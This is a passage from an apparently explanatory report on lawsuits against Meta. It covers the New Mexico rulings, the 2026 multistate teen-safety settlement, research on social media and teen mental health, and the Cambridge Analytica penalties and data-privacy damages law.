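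Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund on top of the jury's penalty. The fund includes $420 million for treatment and $90 million for screening children for mental health problems. An expert for the state had proposed a 15-year programme that included new health centres. Biedscheid reduced it to five years without new buildings, because a longer plan would treat harms that did not yet exist, and he reduced it again because other companies shared the blame.

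His orders about the platforms themselves were also narrower than the state wanted.

| Issue | What Meta must do | What the judge refused, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with adults | Stop recommending children's accounts to adults, and block messages from adults they have no connection with | A ban on encrypted messages on Facebook. Few teenagers in the state use it, and encryption protects other people's privacy |
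| Compulsive use | Stop most notifications at night and in school hours, hide "like" counts by default, and limit under-18s to 90 hours a month | A ban on autoplay and endless scrolling. Rivals could keep both, and a ban might break Section 230 or the First Amendment |
| Algorithms | Nothing | Changes to how they choose posts. The request was vague and would directly alter how content appears |
| Age checks | Ask for proof of age from users its software predicts are under 13, and delete their accounts if they provide none | Stricter checks. A federal privacy law limits collecting children's data, and users would move to other apps |
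| Supervision | Report to the court and the state twice a year | An independent monitor. The state had not defined what the monitor would measure |

Biedscheid also ordered Meta to prevent its AI chatbots from having romantic or sexual conversations with users under 18. Meta had said it was surprised that people did not use the chatbots as intended. Biedscheid answered that a company should expect some users to misuse them.

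The refusals show a weakness of suing one company at a time. The judge found that features such as autoplay and endless scrolling made the apps "irresistibly compelling" for many teenagers, but he left both in place because Meta's competitors were not in court. He said legislators or regulators should deal with a problem common to the whole industry.

The monthly limit does not fit that reasoning well, because it too applies only to Meta. It could also be vulnerable on appeal, because it resembles the default time limits that Gonzalez Rogers had said Section 230 barred plaintiffs from demanding. It would affect only heavy users, since 90 hours a month averages three hours a day. The top 1% of New Mexico's teenage Facebook users spent nearly five hours a day on that app alone.

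### The cases that never reached a verdict

The first federal trial was to be about the costs that students' compulsive use of social media imposed on the Breathitt County school district in Kentucky. Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap settled with the district for $27 million in total, far more than Kaley won. A thousand settlements that size would cost $27 billion, but this gives only a rough idea of what the remaining cases may be worth, because districts vary greatly in size and a company may pay extra to avoid a first verdict.

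The plaintiff in the next Los Angeles trial, due to start on 27 July, was a 15-year-old boy from Florida. He settled with YouTube, TikTok and Snap, then dropped his claim against Meta without receiving any money from it, which was the closest Meta came to a win. *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the boy's lawyers cited the strain of a trial lasting several weeks and the overall success of the litigation.

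Jury selection for another trial began on 28 October. The plaintiffs, a 16-year-old from Illinois and an 18-year-old from Mississippi, blamed the apps for depression, anxiety and eating disorders. According to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026), both had already settled with TikTok and YouTube. Meta settled with one just before the trial and with the other on 30 October. Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reported that Snap, the last defendant, had settled with both by 2 November. Kaley's case therefore remained the only one of these individual claims decided by a jury, and no jury had cleared a company.

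Settling can make sense even for a defendant that expects to win, because a second large verdict would make every remaining case more expensive to settle. It also spares the company's executives further public questioning about internal documents. But it leaves everyone else with one jury's view of one plaintiff as the guide to thousands of claims.

### What the research shows

Most researchers accept that teenagers who use social media heavily report somewhat worse mental health than those who use it less. They disagree about how much of the difference social media causes, because unhappiness may also lead teenagers to use it more.

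Surveys of whole populations cannot easily separate the two. *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) analysed answers from more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. Jean Twenge, a psychologist who later testified for New Mexico, and several colleagues replied that the analysis combined social media with television and games, and girls with boys, and argued that the link was much stronger for girls who used social media heavily. In New Mexico's own 2023 survey, high-school students who used social media more than once an hour were 36% more likely to have symptoms of depression than those who used it less.

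A better test is to compare similar people who got access at different times. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) did this with students at American colleges, which got Facebook one after another between 2004 and 2006. It estimated that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another). Most researchers would call this effect small, but the Facebook of 2004 was a much simpler site than today's apps.

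In the most direct experiments, researchers pay randomly chosen people to stop using an app. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott and colleagues, 2020) found that four weeks without Facebook improved American adults' well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. Allcott and others also ran a trial with Meta before the 2020 election, with more than 35,000 users. In the results, published in 2025, six weeks without Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations, and six weeks without Instagram by 0.04. An improvement of 0.05 standard deviations would move a person from the 50th percentile to the 52nd.

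Meta's own studies point in the same direction but are harder to interpret. In 2020 it ran a study with the survey firm Nielsen in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta stopped the project and later said the method was flawed. The participants knew they had quit, so some may have reported feeling better because they expected to, though the same is true of the academic trials. The "one in three" on the 2019 slide referred to girls who already felt bad about their bodies. Meta said that on 11 of the 12 issues its researchers asked about, more of the girls who were struggling thought Instagram helped than thought it hurt. These were the girls' own opinions of what had affected them, which are weak evidence of whether Instagram caused either effect. In 2022, Meta employees reported that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given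 week showed signs of problematic use.

The estimates presented in Santa Fe were much larger than those from the trials. Zachary Ward, an expert for the state, calculated that 26% of young New Mexicans with symptoms of depression would not have had them without social media. If a quarter of a group counts as depressed and everyone's mood improves by 0.05 standard deviations, the share with depression falls from 25% to about 23.4%. That removes one case in 16, compared with more than one in four in Ward's estimate.

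The gap may exist because the large trials enrolled adults, lasted only weeks, and could not undo years of earlier use. A teenager who quits alone also has friends who are all still online. But Ward may well have overestimated the effect, because he relied heavily on a survey taken at one point in time and could adjust only for the other influences it had recorded. Meta's experts testified that the research does not definitively show that social media causes mental illness. In 2023 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, had likewise concluded that the evidence did not show an effect on adolescents' health at the population level. Biedscheid thought Meta's experts had used too strict a standard, and preferred to consider the studies together with the testimony of doctors and teachers and what Meta's own staff had written.

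### One person and the average

A small average effect is compatible with serious harm to a few people. If 50 of 1,000 users are badly hurt, each getting worse by a full standard deviation, and the other 950 do not change, the average effect is 0.05 standard deviations, about what the trials found. If some of the others benefit, the average could be zero.

Kaley's jury had to decide whether she was one of the 50. It had evidence that no population study contains, including her medical records, her account of her childhood and the hundreds of selfies she had posted. It also only had to find her claim more likely true than not, a much lower standard than researchers use before saying that one thing causes another.

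The jury's answer may still be wrong, and two of the twelve jurors disagreed with it. Nobody can observe how Kaley would have turned out without Instagram, and abuse at home could have produced many of the same symptoms. If serious harm is rare, most heavy users who become depressed would have become depressed anyway, and a jury that sees only one user may find it hard to tell whether she is one of them.

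The average matters more in cases like New Mexico's, where the state wants money to treat a whole population. Biedscheid wrote that he would have found a nuisance even without Ward's percentages, because it was highly probable that Meta's methods of holding teenagers' attention would increase anxiety, depression and lack of sleep. That reasoning may be enough to establish liability, but it does not show how many children need treatment because of Meta, and most of the $567 million is for treatment.

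## What did the states gain and give up in the 2026 Meta settlement?

On 26 August 2026, twenty days after the New Mexico ruling, Meta settled with 47 other states, the District of Columbia and three territories. It promised them about $12 billion over ten years and agreed to limit how long teenagers can use Facebook and Instagram. In return, the states gave up claims. Four of those states alone had been seeking about $200 billion.

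### A trial cut short

On 24 October 2023, a group of states sued Meta in federal court in California. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, sorts their allegations into three groups. The states said Meta had made deceptive statements about the risks of its platforms, used features that induce compulsive use in minors, and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. The first two fell under state consumer protection laws and the third under the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. Meta denied all the allegations.

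The states sued over Meta's designs and statements, not over users' posts, to try to avoid Section 230 (Fortune, 2026). A ruling in June 2026 sent the case to trial, and Meta's appeal failed. The trial opened in Oakland on 18 August with the claims of California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey. Arturo Béjar, the former Facebook safety manager, was among the witnesses. The trial was due to last through October (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*), but Meta settled in the second week.

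Meta had warned that the litigation could cost it up to $1.4 trillion. Even a possible loss of $200 billion gave it a strong reason to settle, because if it saw more than a 6% chance of losing that much, its expected loss was greater than the $12 billion settlement.

Judge Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal on the day she received it, as MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026) reported. That left outsiders no time to object. In their *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), the two sides told her that they had negotiated for more than two years. Under the legal test they set out, a consent judgment must be fair, reasonable and equitable and must not violate the law or public policy. She did not have to decide who would have won.

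### What Meta has to change

Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Its obligations last ten years, and some become stricter if its rivals accept similar terms.

| | Now | If rivals accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Default daily limit for teenagers | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram together | One hour on each app |
| Default block at night | Midnight to 6 a.m. | Nine hours |
| Payments to the states | About $12 billion | About $5 billion more |

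Meta must also turn off push notifications during school hours, hide "like" counts from teenagers, and block filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. A supervising parent can change the first two settings. Teenagers will be able to choose a chronological feed instead of one selected by an algorithm. Within a year, Meta must be able to distinguish between children under 13, teenagers and adults with a required level of accuracy.

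The states might not have won the time limit at trial, because Gonzalez Rogers had ruled out claims for one in the families' cases. The new limit of two hours a day, or about 60 hours a month, is also stricter than New Mexico's limit of 90 hours a month. But the endless feed and the engagement algorithm, which Gonzalez Rogers had also excluded from the families' cases, stay on by default.

Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general will jointly choose an independent auditor to check whether the company complies. The auditor can see internal documents and raw data, and can report problems directly to the committee. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta has to draw up a plan to correct it, but does not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit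 reports confidential. Parents would then be unable to judge how safe the apps are. The tobacco settlement, by contrast, put the companies' documents in a public archive.

The states can spend the money on after-school programmes and mental health services, among other things. People who were harmed receive no direct payment, but individuals and school districts can still sue. The states also kept claims from certain other investigations, which Colorado's attorney general listed in a letter the day before the settlement. PPC Land, a marketing news site, noted that the letter is not attached to the judgment, so the public can't tell what it covers.

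### Four totals and a percentage

News reports gave different totals for the deal. New Jersey's attorney general, who helped lead the states, put the guaranteed minimum at $12.1 billion and the maximum at $17.1 billion. Techopedia put the maximum at $16.68 billion. That figure probably leaves out $459 million that Meta is paying most of the same states over older privacy claims, since adding it gives almost exactly $17.1 billion. A third total, $18 billion, includes Texas, which settled separately for more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

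Spread over ten years, $12 billion is $1.2 billion a year, or about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The maximum payout would be about 0.85%, close to the "1% tax" in Fortune's headline. Because the payments are delayed, Meta could cover the $12 billion by setting aside about $7.4 billion today, assuming it pays in equal yearly instalments and can earn 10% on its money. Meta's shares rose 2.3% after the announcement.

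The tobacco settlement cost its companies a much larger share of their sales than Meta's settlement costs Meta. It cost roughly 19 cents a pack in 1999, or about 7% of the retail price of about $2.70. The share of the manufacturers' own revenue was higher, because shops and governments took part of that price. Meta's percentage is low partly because its revenue is worldwide and the settlement covers only American states. But even if only a third of Meta's revenue came from the United States, the yearly cost would be under 2% of that third.

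Unlike the tobacco settlement payments, which rise with sales, Meta's stay the same however much time teenagers spend on its apps. The states therefore have no financial interest in keeping teenagers online, but only the time limits and other design changes, not the payments, discourage Meta from keeping them there.

Florida refused to join and is still suing Meta. *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026) reports that Florida accused the other states of settling for "peanuts". The settling states and territories have about 285 million people, so the guaranteed money comes to roughly $42 per resident. Texas got a little over $30 per resident. New Mexico's two awards over harm to children total $942 million, or nearly $450 for each of its 2.1 million residents.

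That comparison supports Florida's complaint, but only if New Mexico's awards survive on appeal. Every state would also have had to win its own case, and some might have lost. The Wisconsin Department of Justice (2026) called the deal the largest state consumer protection settlement with a single company outside tobacco.

### A bonus for bringing in rivals

The most unusual term is an extra $5 billion that Meta pays only if its competitors take on similar limits on daily use and night-time access, similar age checks, and comparable payments. They can do so through a settlement, verified voluntary compliance, or a new law. Bansal and Hendrix list TikTok, YouTube and Snap as the competitors that have to take part, while Calvert names only TikTok and YouTube's owner, Google. He estimates that each of those two would pay about $5.3 billion.

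Meta has a reason to want this even though it would pay more. A teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok, so Meta loses users' time and the teenager may be no better off. Judge Biedscheid had faced the same problem in New Mexico. Within hours of settling, Meta published an open letter urging TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same protections. The technology newsletter Platformer compared the arrangement to a prisoner's dilemma and said such rules should be a matter for Congress.

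Other clauses also protect Meta's position. A state that signed must offer Meta any better terms it gives a competitor for comparable claims. The condition about rivals can lapse if a new app attracts at least 5 million teenagers who use it for 30 minutes a day, for four months in a row.

Daphne Keller, a specialist in internet law, calls the extra money a "bounty" that a company pays state officials to impose rules on its competitors, and says she has found no precedent for it. The closest parallel in this history is the set of laws that state legislatures passed to protect the tobacco settlement from cheaper competitors. Here, however, attorneys general would negotiate these terms privately.

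The attorneys general already had reasons to pursue the other companies. Pennsylvania Attorney General Dave Sunday said after the settlement that the states would keep pressing those companies to change. But the bonus gives the states a financial reason to demand the terms that suit Meta, even if other terms would protect children better on TikTok or YouTube.

### TikTok and Alabama

TikTok settled separately with Alabama on 25 September 2026, just before trial. Alabama had strong incentives to settle. Its share of the Meta settlement was $117 million, and Everett (2026) reported in *Alabama wins landmark $117 million settlement against Meta* that another $50 million depended on the TikTok case.

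TikTok agreed to pay Alabama up to $300 million. Keller found that the state gets $116.2 million up front and the other $183.8 million only if enough other attorneys general settle with TikTok. Alabama therefore has a financial interest in persuading other states to settle.

Mallon (2026) reports in *Alabama teens getting their own version of TikTok under sweeping $100M deal* that teenagers in Alabama will have a two-hour daily limit and an overnight curfew on TikTok, and will lose its customised "For You" page. Keller concludes from the full text that TikTok's commitments are weaker than Meta's, although these terms sound at least as strict. If she is right, Meta could try to use its better-terms clause to ask Alabama for easier conditions.

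By mid-November there was no sign that YouTube or Snap had accepted similar terms from the states, or that other states had joined Alabama's deal. TikTok agreed in August to pay the federal Justice Department $400 million in a separate case.

### Is it strong enough?

The states defend the settlement mainly for its design changes. In *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), the California Attorney General promised that the changes would reduce the risk of harm within months. Some youth advocates agree. Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance said that hiding like counts, muting notifications and letting teenagers turn off algorithmic feeds were protections they had wanted for years.

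Béjar called the settlement a significant milestone but said serious problems remained. He wants Meta to be required to show better results, with an independent party measuring the harm young people experience. The settlement mostly requires Meta to provide particular features, so the company could comply fully even if unwanted sexual advances on Instagram stayed as common as before. The auditor can check whether the protections work but cannot order Meta to adopt better ones.

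Meetali Jain, who runs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, argues that the settlement relies too much on parents and too little on changing the algorithms that keep children online. The 5Rights Foundation's *Meta settles in landmark child safety trial* similarly argues that limits on access and optional features do not fix the design behind the harm. A chronological feed helps only teenagers who choose it, and those who find it hardest to stop scrolling may be the least likely to choose it. A default time limit is stronger because it applies automatically.

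### Rules that a legislature could not pass

Some critics think the states went too far. Keller argues that settlements like these let governments get around the First Amendment by getting a company to agree to terms they could not lawfully impose. *The First Amendment Problems With Meta's $17 Billion Deal* (Kosseff, 2026) gives the example of like counts. California passed a law that hid them from minors, but the Ninth Circuit blocked it in 2025 because there were less restrictive ways to protect minors' mental health. Meta has now agreed to hide the counts by default in 47 states.

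Kosseff also objects to Meta's promise to show teenagers less "age inappropriate content", a term that covers gambling and "risky stunts". He worries that Meta will remove useful information, such as educational material about drugs or eating disorders. Meta may choose such rules for itself, but he thinks it raises a constitutional problem when states use a lawsuit to make them binding.

The states' best answer is that Meta agreed to the settlement. It had experienced lawyers, and the judgment records that both sides acted "freely and voluntarily". Kosseff replies that a company facing a possible $1.4 trillion loss was under pressure, and he cites a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court said officials may not use state power to suppress speech they dislike. But every defendant who settles is under some pressure, and few settlements would stand if that were enough to cancel them. The tobacco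 companies, for example, were also under pressure when they agreed to limits on their marketing.

Kosseff's stronger argument is that the settlement affects people who never agreed to it. The limits on cigarette makers covered their own marketing, whereas this deal affects what millions of teenagers can see. It also affects adults, because Meta has to estimate everyone's age to find the teenagers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation warned in its *EFF Statement on Meta Settlement* (Greene, 2026) that estimating ages means collecting more personal information from users of all ages. It also warned that states could use data they obtain under the agreement in other investigations, for example into abortions.

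Calvert lists these objections alongside the complaint that Meta is paying too little, and calls the deal a ten-year experiment. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, reaches the opposite conclusion to Keller. She says Meta has admitted that law enforcers can regulate its platforms by asking a court to approve the design changes. That doesn't follow, because a company can agree to terms that a court couldn't have imposed. Neither Meta nor the states have much reason to raise the First Amendment problem now, so a court may not consider it unless a user or another platform sues.

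## What did Facebook pay for Cambridge Analytica, and why do most data cases pay so little?

Meta's August 2026 settlement with the states was mainly about teenagers, but it also included $459 million for the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In March 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. Regulators, users, shareholders and states have since pursued Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, over much the same facts. The amounts range from £500,000 to $25 billion, and very little of the money has gone to the people whose data the firm took.

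### One quiz and 87 million people

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, paid roughly 300,000 people a few dollars each to take a personality quiz through a Facebook app. At the time, Facebook let apps collect information about a user's friends as well as the user. The quiz therefore gathered data on up to 87 million people, including many who had never heard of it, or almost 300 on average for each person who took it. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, which built psychological profiles of American voters and used them to target political advertising, including for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign.

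Facebook had already made promises about this kind of sharing. In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, accused it of telling users that their information was private and then passing it on. The company accepted a consent order, which became final in 2012, and agreed to stop collecting and sharing data on users and their friends without their consent, according to *Mark Zuckerberg hoped the Supreme Court would dismiss an $8 billion privacy* (Dale and Ortutay, 2025). The FTC generally cannot fine a company for deceiving consumers the first time, but because of the order it could now seek a civil penalty from Facebook for each breach. By 2019 the maximum was more than $40,000 per violation.

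In April 2014 Facebook announced that it would end apps' access to friends' data, but it gave existing apps another year, during which Kogan collected most of his data. The company knew what he had done with the data by December 2015, when The Guardian reported it. Facebook removed his app and told him and Cambridge Analytica to delete the data, but it did not tell the affected users for more than two years. *The $459 Million Cambridge Analytica Reckoning Buried in Meta's Teen Safety Settlement* (Kint, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg cut a reference to Cambridge Analytica from the draft of a public video statement in 2017.

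### What each body collected

Britain's Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, fined Facebook £500,000 in October 2018. That was the maximum under the law in force at the time of the breach, and it equaled about six minutes of Facebook's revenue. The European Union's newer law, which had taken effect that May, would have allowed a fine of up to about $1.6 billion. Facebook appealed, then paid in 2019 without admitting liability. Cambridge Analytica had shut down by then. One of its affiliates paid a £15,000 fine for ignoring an order to hand over the data it held on an American professor.

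The FTC's penalty in July 2019 was $5 billion, about 9% of Facebook's revenue for the previous year. Besides Cambridge Analytica, it covered allegations that Facebook had misled users about facial recognition and had targeted advertising using phone numbers that people had given for security. A new 20-year order required a privacy committee on the board, a privacy review of each new product, and regular certificates of compliance from Zuckerberg, with possible criminal penalties if he signed a false one.

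The commissioners approved the deal by three votes to two. The majority thought a court would probably have awarded less after years of litigation. Rohit Chopra dissented, objecting that Facebook could still decide for itself how much data to collect, and that the deal protected its executives from claims the FTC had not fully investigated. Rebecca Slaughter also dissented, and would have sued both Facebook and Zuckerberg. In May 2023 the FTC accused Meta of breaking the new order too, which Meta denied.

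On the day of the FTC settlement, Facebook also agreed to pay $100 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. For more than two years, the company had warned investors that someone might misuse its users' data, although it knew this had already happened.

Users began a class action against Facebook in 2018. Facebook argued that its user agreements disclosed its practices, and that people who share information on a social network should not expect it to stay private. The judge penalised the company and its law firm for resisting discovery in a "sustained, concerted, bad-faith effort" to wear the plaintiffs down. In July 2022, a court filing showed that Zuckerberg would have to answer the plaintiffs' questions for up to six hours. The next month, Meta told the court it had agreed to settle. The settlement amount, disclosed that December, was $725 million,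 a record for a data privacy class action (Rosenblatt (2022), in *Facebook parent Meta pays record $725 million to settle Cambridge Analytica scandal*).

About 250 million people, nearly everyone in the United States who had used Facebook between 2007 and 2022, could claim a share of the settlement. If all of them had claimed, each would have received less than $3. About 18 million made valid claims, and the average payment was about $30 after lawyers took about a quarter of the fund. Claimants received the money in 2025, a decade after Facebook learned of the misuse.

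Shareholders sued Facebook's directors, including Zuckerberg. They alleged that the board had overpaid the FTC by billions to protect him from personal liability, and wanted the directors to reimburse the company for more than $8 billion in fines and costs. The trial opened in Delaware in July 2025. Jeffrey Zients, a former director, testified that nothing had indicated that Zuckerberg had done anything wrong. The directors settled after the first day, before Zuckerberg had to testify, for $190 million, about 2% of the claim. That money goes to Meta because the shareholders sued on the company's behalf.

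| Who pursued the company | What the claim was about | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| UK Information Commissioner, 2018 | Failure to protect users' data | £500,000 |
| FTC, 2019 | Breaking the 2012 order and deceiving users | $5 billion |
| Securities and Exchange Commission, 2019 | Misleading investors | $100 million |
| Users, 2022 | Sharing data without consent | $725 million |
| Shareholders, 2025 | Directors' failure in their duties | $190 million, paid to Meta |
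| 46 states and two territories, 2026 | Claims under state law | $459 million |
| New Mexico, 2026 | Misleading statements to the public | $25 billion, disputed by Meta |

The $459 million in the August 2026 settlement averages less than $10 million for each state or territory. In return, the states and territories gave up even claims based on facts they do not yet know. Kint, who runs a trade association of online publishers, argues that such deals close a case before the public has a full account of it. He cites Facebook's internal report on its investigation of other apps, which became public only through litigation. The report showed that tens of thousands of developers linked to countries including China, Russia and Iran had access to user data. Kint also believes the deal ended the District of Columbia's lawsuits over the scandal, but the District's attorney general told Bloomberg that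 its case was continuing (Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Deal Faces New Mexico-Sized Hole Linked to Cambridge Analytica*).

### New Mexico's $25 billion

New Mexico had sued in 2021 and refused to join the other states. Its case went to a jury in Santa Fe in September 2026. The state based it on what Facebook had told the public about privacy, misinformation and hate speech, so it did not have to put a value on anyone's data. The evidence included Zuckerberg's 2010 promise to users: "We do not and never will sell any of your information to anyone" (Hendricks (2026), in *Potential $219 billion penalty*).

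The jurors considered 29 statements and decided that 26 of them were misleading. The company won a few points. The jury did not accept, for example, that Facebook had lied about removing harmful content such as misinformation about COVID-19 (Schuettler (2026), in *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections*). To count the violations, the jury multiplied the misleading statements by the number of New Mexicans who might have seen or heard them. That produced nearly 44 million violations in a state with 2.1 million people, or about 1.7 million for each statement. The maximum penalty under New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act is $5,000 per violation, so the calculation in the judgment was

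43,899,720 × $5,000 = $219,498,600,000

On 21 October Judge Francis Mathew held that the law would justify that whole amount, then cut it to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. The state had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, or about $800 to $900 per violation. Meta had argued for no more than $3.45 billion, or about $79 per violation.

Mathew justified a severe penalty by citing what the company's leaders knew. Many of the statements came from Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, then the chief operating officer, and the statements continued after employees had warned that Facebook could not keep its promises. Users could not check the promises themselves. After the scandal broke, Facebook said it would tell people when apps had misused their data, but it notified them about only two apps out of thousands. Apps tied to misuse had accessed the data of at least 1.1 million New Mexicans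 (Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*). Mathew called the company's investigation of those apps "willfully ineffective". He wrote that when Facebook promised a thorough inquiry, it knew its records were too poor to carry one out (Smalley (2026), in *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling*).

C.J. Mahoney, Meta's chief legal officer, called the case "a tax on speech" and said the company was confident of winning on appeal. Meta maintains that it does not sell user data and that the state never proved anyone was misled. Its strongest argument is probably about how the violations were counted. Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, told Reuters that the judgment's weakest point was the state's failure to prove that any particular person saw or relied on a statement. Eric Goldman, the law professor who had commented on the Snapchat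 ruling, asked how many times the same company can dupe one person. Daryl Lim of Penn State was less sure that Meta would succeed, because the legislature chose to allow a penalty for every wilful violation (Knauth and Novak Jones (2026), in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*).

Goldman's objection makes a large difference to the total. New Mexico had 1.4 million active Facebook users in 2020. If the jury had counted each of them once, the maximum would have been $7 billion. The jury in the state's child-safety case counted people that way, which is one reason its penalty was only $375 million.

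Even after the judge's reduction, the penalty is about four times what the FTC, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the users and the other states obtained together. It comes to almost $12,000 for every New Mexican. At that rate, Meta would owe the whole country about $4 trillion, roughly twice what the company is worth. No court could sensibly apply that rate in every state. The best defence of the penalty is that almost every other state settled for very little, so Meta's total bill for the scandal would still be only about $31 billion, less than half of its $64.6 billion revenue for the third quarter of 2026 (Meta, 2026).

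By late October Meta had said it would appeal but had not yet done so. It had set aside an undisclosed amount for the case and warned investors that it might have to post a costly bond (Rijo (2026), in *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows*). Accounting rules require a company to set money aside when it considers a loss probable and can estimate it, so Meta evidently expects to pay something. Mathew had not yet decided whether to order changes to Meta's conduct, such as the independent monitor the state wants.

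The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, expects an appeal to take three or four years. For most defendants in this history, such a delay would have made the penalty cheaper. But this judgment grows by 15%, or $3.75 billion, a year, which is probably more than Meta could earn by investing the money. Interest runs only from the judgment, not from 2014, when Kogan collected the data. None of the money will go to Facebook users, because the state constitution reserves it for building schools and other public projects.

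### Why one person's claim is worth so little

A court that awards compensation has to name an amount. The family whose house burned down could show a repair bill, but it is much harder to say what a woman lost when a stranger copied the list of pages she had liked on Facebook, though she may reasonably feel wronged. Cambridge Analytica reportedly covered about $800,000 of Kogan's costs, or about one cent per profile. Nobody has shown that its advertisements changed any particular person's vote. When the UK Information Commissioner finished her investigation in 2020, she reported that people inside the firm had doubted the accuracy of its methods.

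British law has the same problem. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), a consumer campaigner sued on behalf of more than 4 million iPhone users, saying Google had secretly tracked them. He suggested £750 each, or about £3 billion in total. The UK Supreme Court refused to let the claim go ahead because he wanted the same sum for everyone without proving what had happened to any of them, and losing control of one's data was not enough by itself to justify compensation.

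In some laws, the US Congress tried to avoid the pricing problem by setting the amount of damages in advance. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires companies that report on consumers to take care over accuracy, allows $100 to $1,000 for each person affected by a wilful violation, with no need to prove a loss. But a plaintiff in federal court must also have standing, which the Supreme Court has made harder to show.

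The first of its two main decisions concerned Thomas Robins, who discovered that Spokeo, a website that sells profiles of people, had wrongly described him as a well-off married man with children and a graduate degree. He said these flattering errors had hurt his job search. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), the Court held that a breach of the statute did not automatically give him standing. He also needed a concrete injury, which could be intangible but had to be real. The Court gave a wrong postcode as an example of an error that would probably harm nobody. It sent the case back, and a lower court found that Robins's injury was concrete enough.

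*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) had a much larger effect. In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California, and the dealer refused to sell to him because his credit report carried an alert that his name matched one on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion, the credit agency, had compared only first and last names, and it had put similar alerts in 8,184 other people's files. A jury awarded each of the 8,185 people about $984 under the statute and $6,353 in punitive damages, for a total of $60 million. An appeals court lowered the punitive damages, reducing the total to about $40 million, or $4,921 each.

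The Supreme Court then held, by five votes to four, that only 1,853 people had suffered a concrete injury from TransUnion's careless matching, because it had sent their files to businesses during the period the case covered. The other 6,332 files had stayed in TransUnion's own records. The Court compared the people in those files to someone insulted in a letter that the writer left in a desk drawer. At $4,921 each, the 1,853 claims were worth $9.1 million. TransUnion settled for $9 million in 2022.

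Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that Congress could create a personal right and let people sue when a company violated it. He also pointed out that state courts have their own rules on standing, so companies might face the same claims there. The ruling is still a serious obstacle for many victims of data breaches, because they often cannot show that the thieves have used their information.

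In 2019 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the Facebook users had standing to sue, because sharing people's private information with strangers is an injury in itself, even if it leads to no further harm. He also rejected the argument that people give up their privacy when they share something with friends. But the users had no easy way to get a large sum for that injury.

### When a statute sets the price

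Illinois gave its residents such a way in 2008, when it passed the Biometric Information Privacy Act. A company must get a person's written consent before it collects a fingerprint, a face scan or similar data. People can sue a company that violates their rights under the act for $1,000 if it was negligent, or $5,000 if it was reckless or acted on purpose. Legislators worried that people cannot replace a stolen fingerprint as they can a stolen password. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court let a mother sue an amusement park that had taken her 14-year-old son's thumbprint for a season pass, although she did not claim that anyone had misused it. The court reasoned that the violation was itself the injury.

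Facebook scanned faces in users' photos to suggest whom to tag. Illinois users sued, and in 2020 the company agreed to pay them $650 million. About 1.6 million people filed claims, and each got roughly $400. The class action over Cambridge Analytica, a better-known scandal, covered users across the whole country, yet its fund was only slightly larger and its claimants got about $30 each.

Texas has a similar law with a maximum of $25,000 per violation, but only its attorney general can enforce it. In July 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over the same face-tagging feature. In May 2025 Google agreed to pay the state $1.375 billion to end claims over face and voice data, location tracking and private browsing. The money from both settlements went to the state, not to the people whose faces the companies had scanned. In 2022, 40 other states had together accepted $391.5 million from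 Google over location tracking. Texas's deal with Google covered more claims, so the two are not directly comparable, but the threat of $25,000 per violation gave Texas much greater leverage.

Two verdicts in San Francisco, about a month apart, show the same difference. Flo, a period-tracking app, asked women about their cycles, sex lives and pregnancies, and software in the app from Meta and Google sent some of the answers to those companies. Google settled for $48 million and Flo for $8 million. Meta did not settle, and in August 2025 the jury found that it had broken a 1967 California law against eavesdropping. That law allows $5,000 per violation without proof of loss, so Meta could owe $5 billion for every million women with a valid claim.

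The second case was about a Google setting that was supposed to let people stop the company from saving their activity in apps. Google kept collecting data from other companies' apps even when users had switched the setting off, and argued that the data was not linked to their identities. In September 2025 the jury found that Google had invaded users' privacy, but it rejected the only claim based on a statute, a California computer law. It also found no malice, which ruled out punitive damages. The plaintiffs had asked for more than $31 billion, and the jury awarded $425.7 million to 98 million people, or about $4 each.

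### What counts as one violation?

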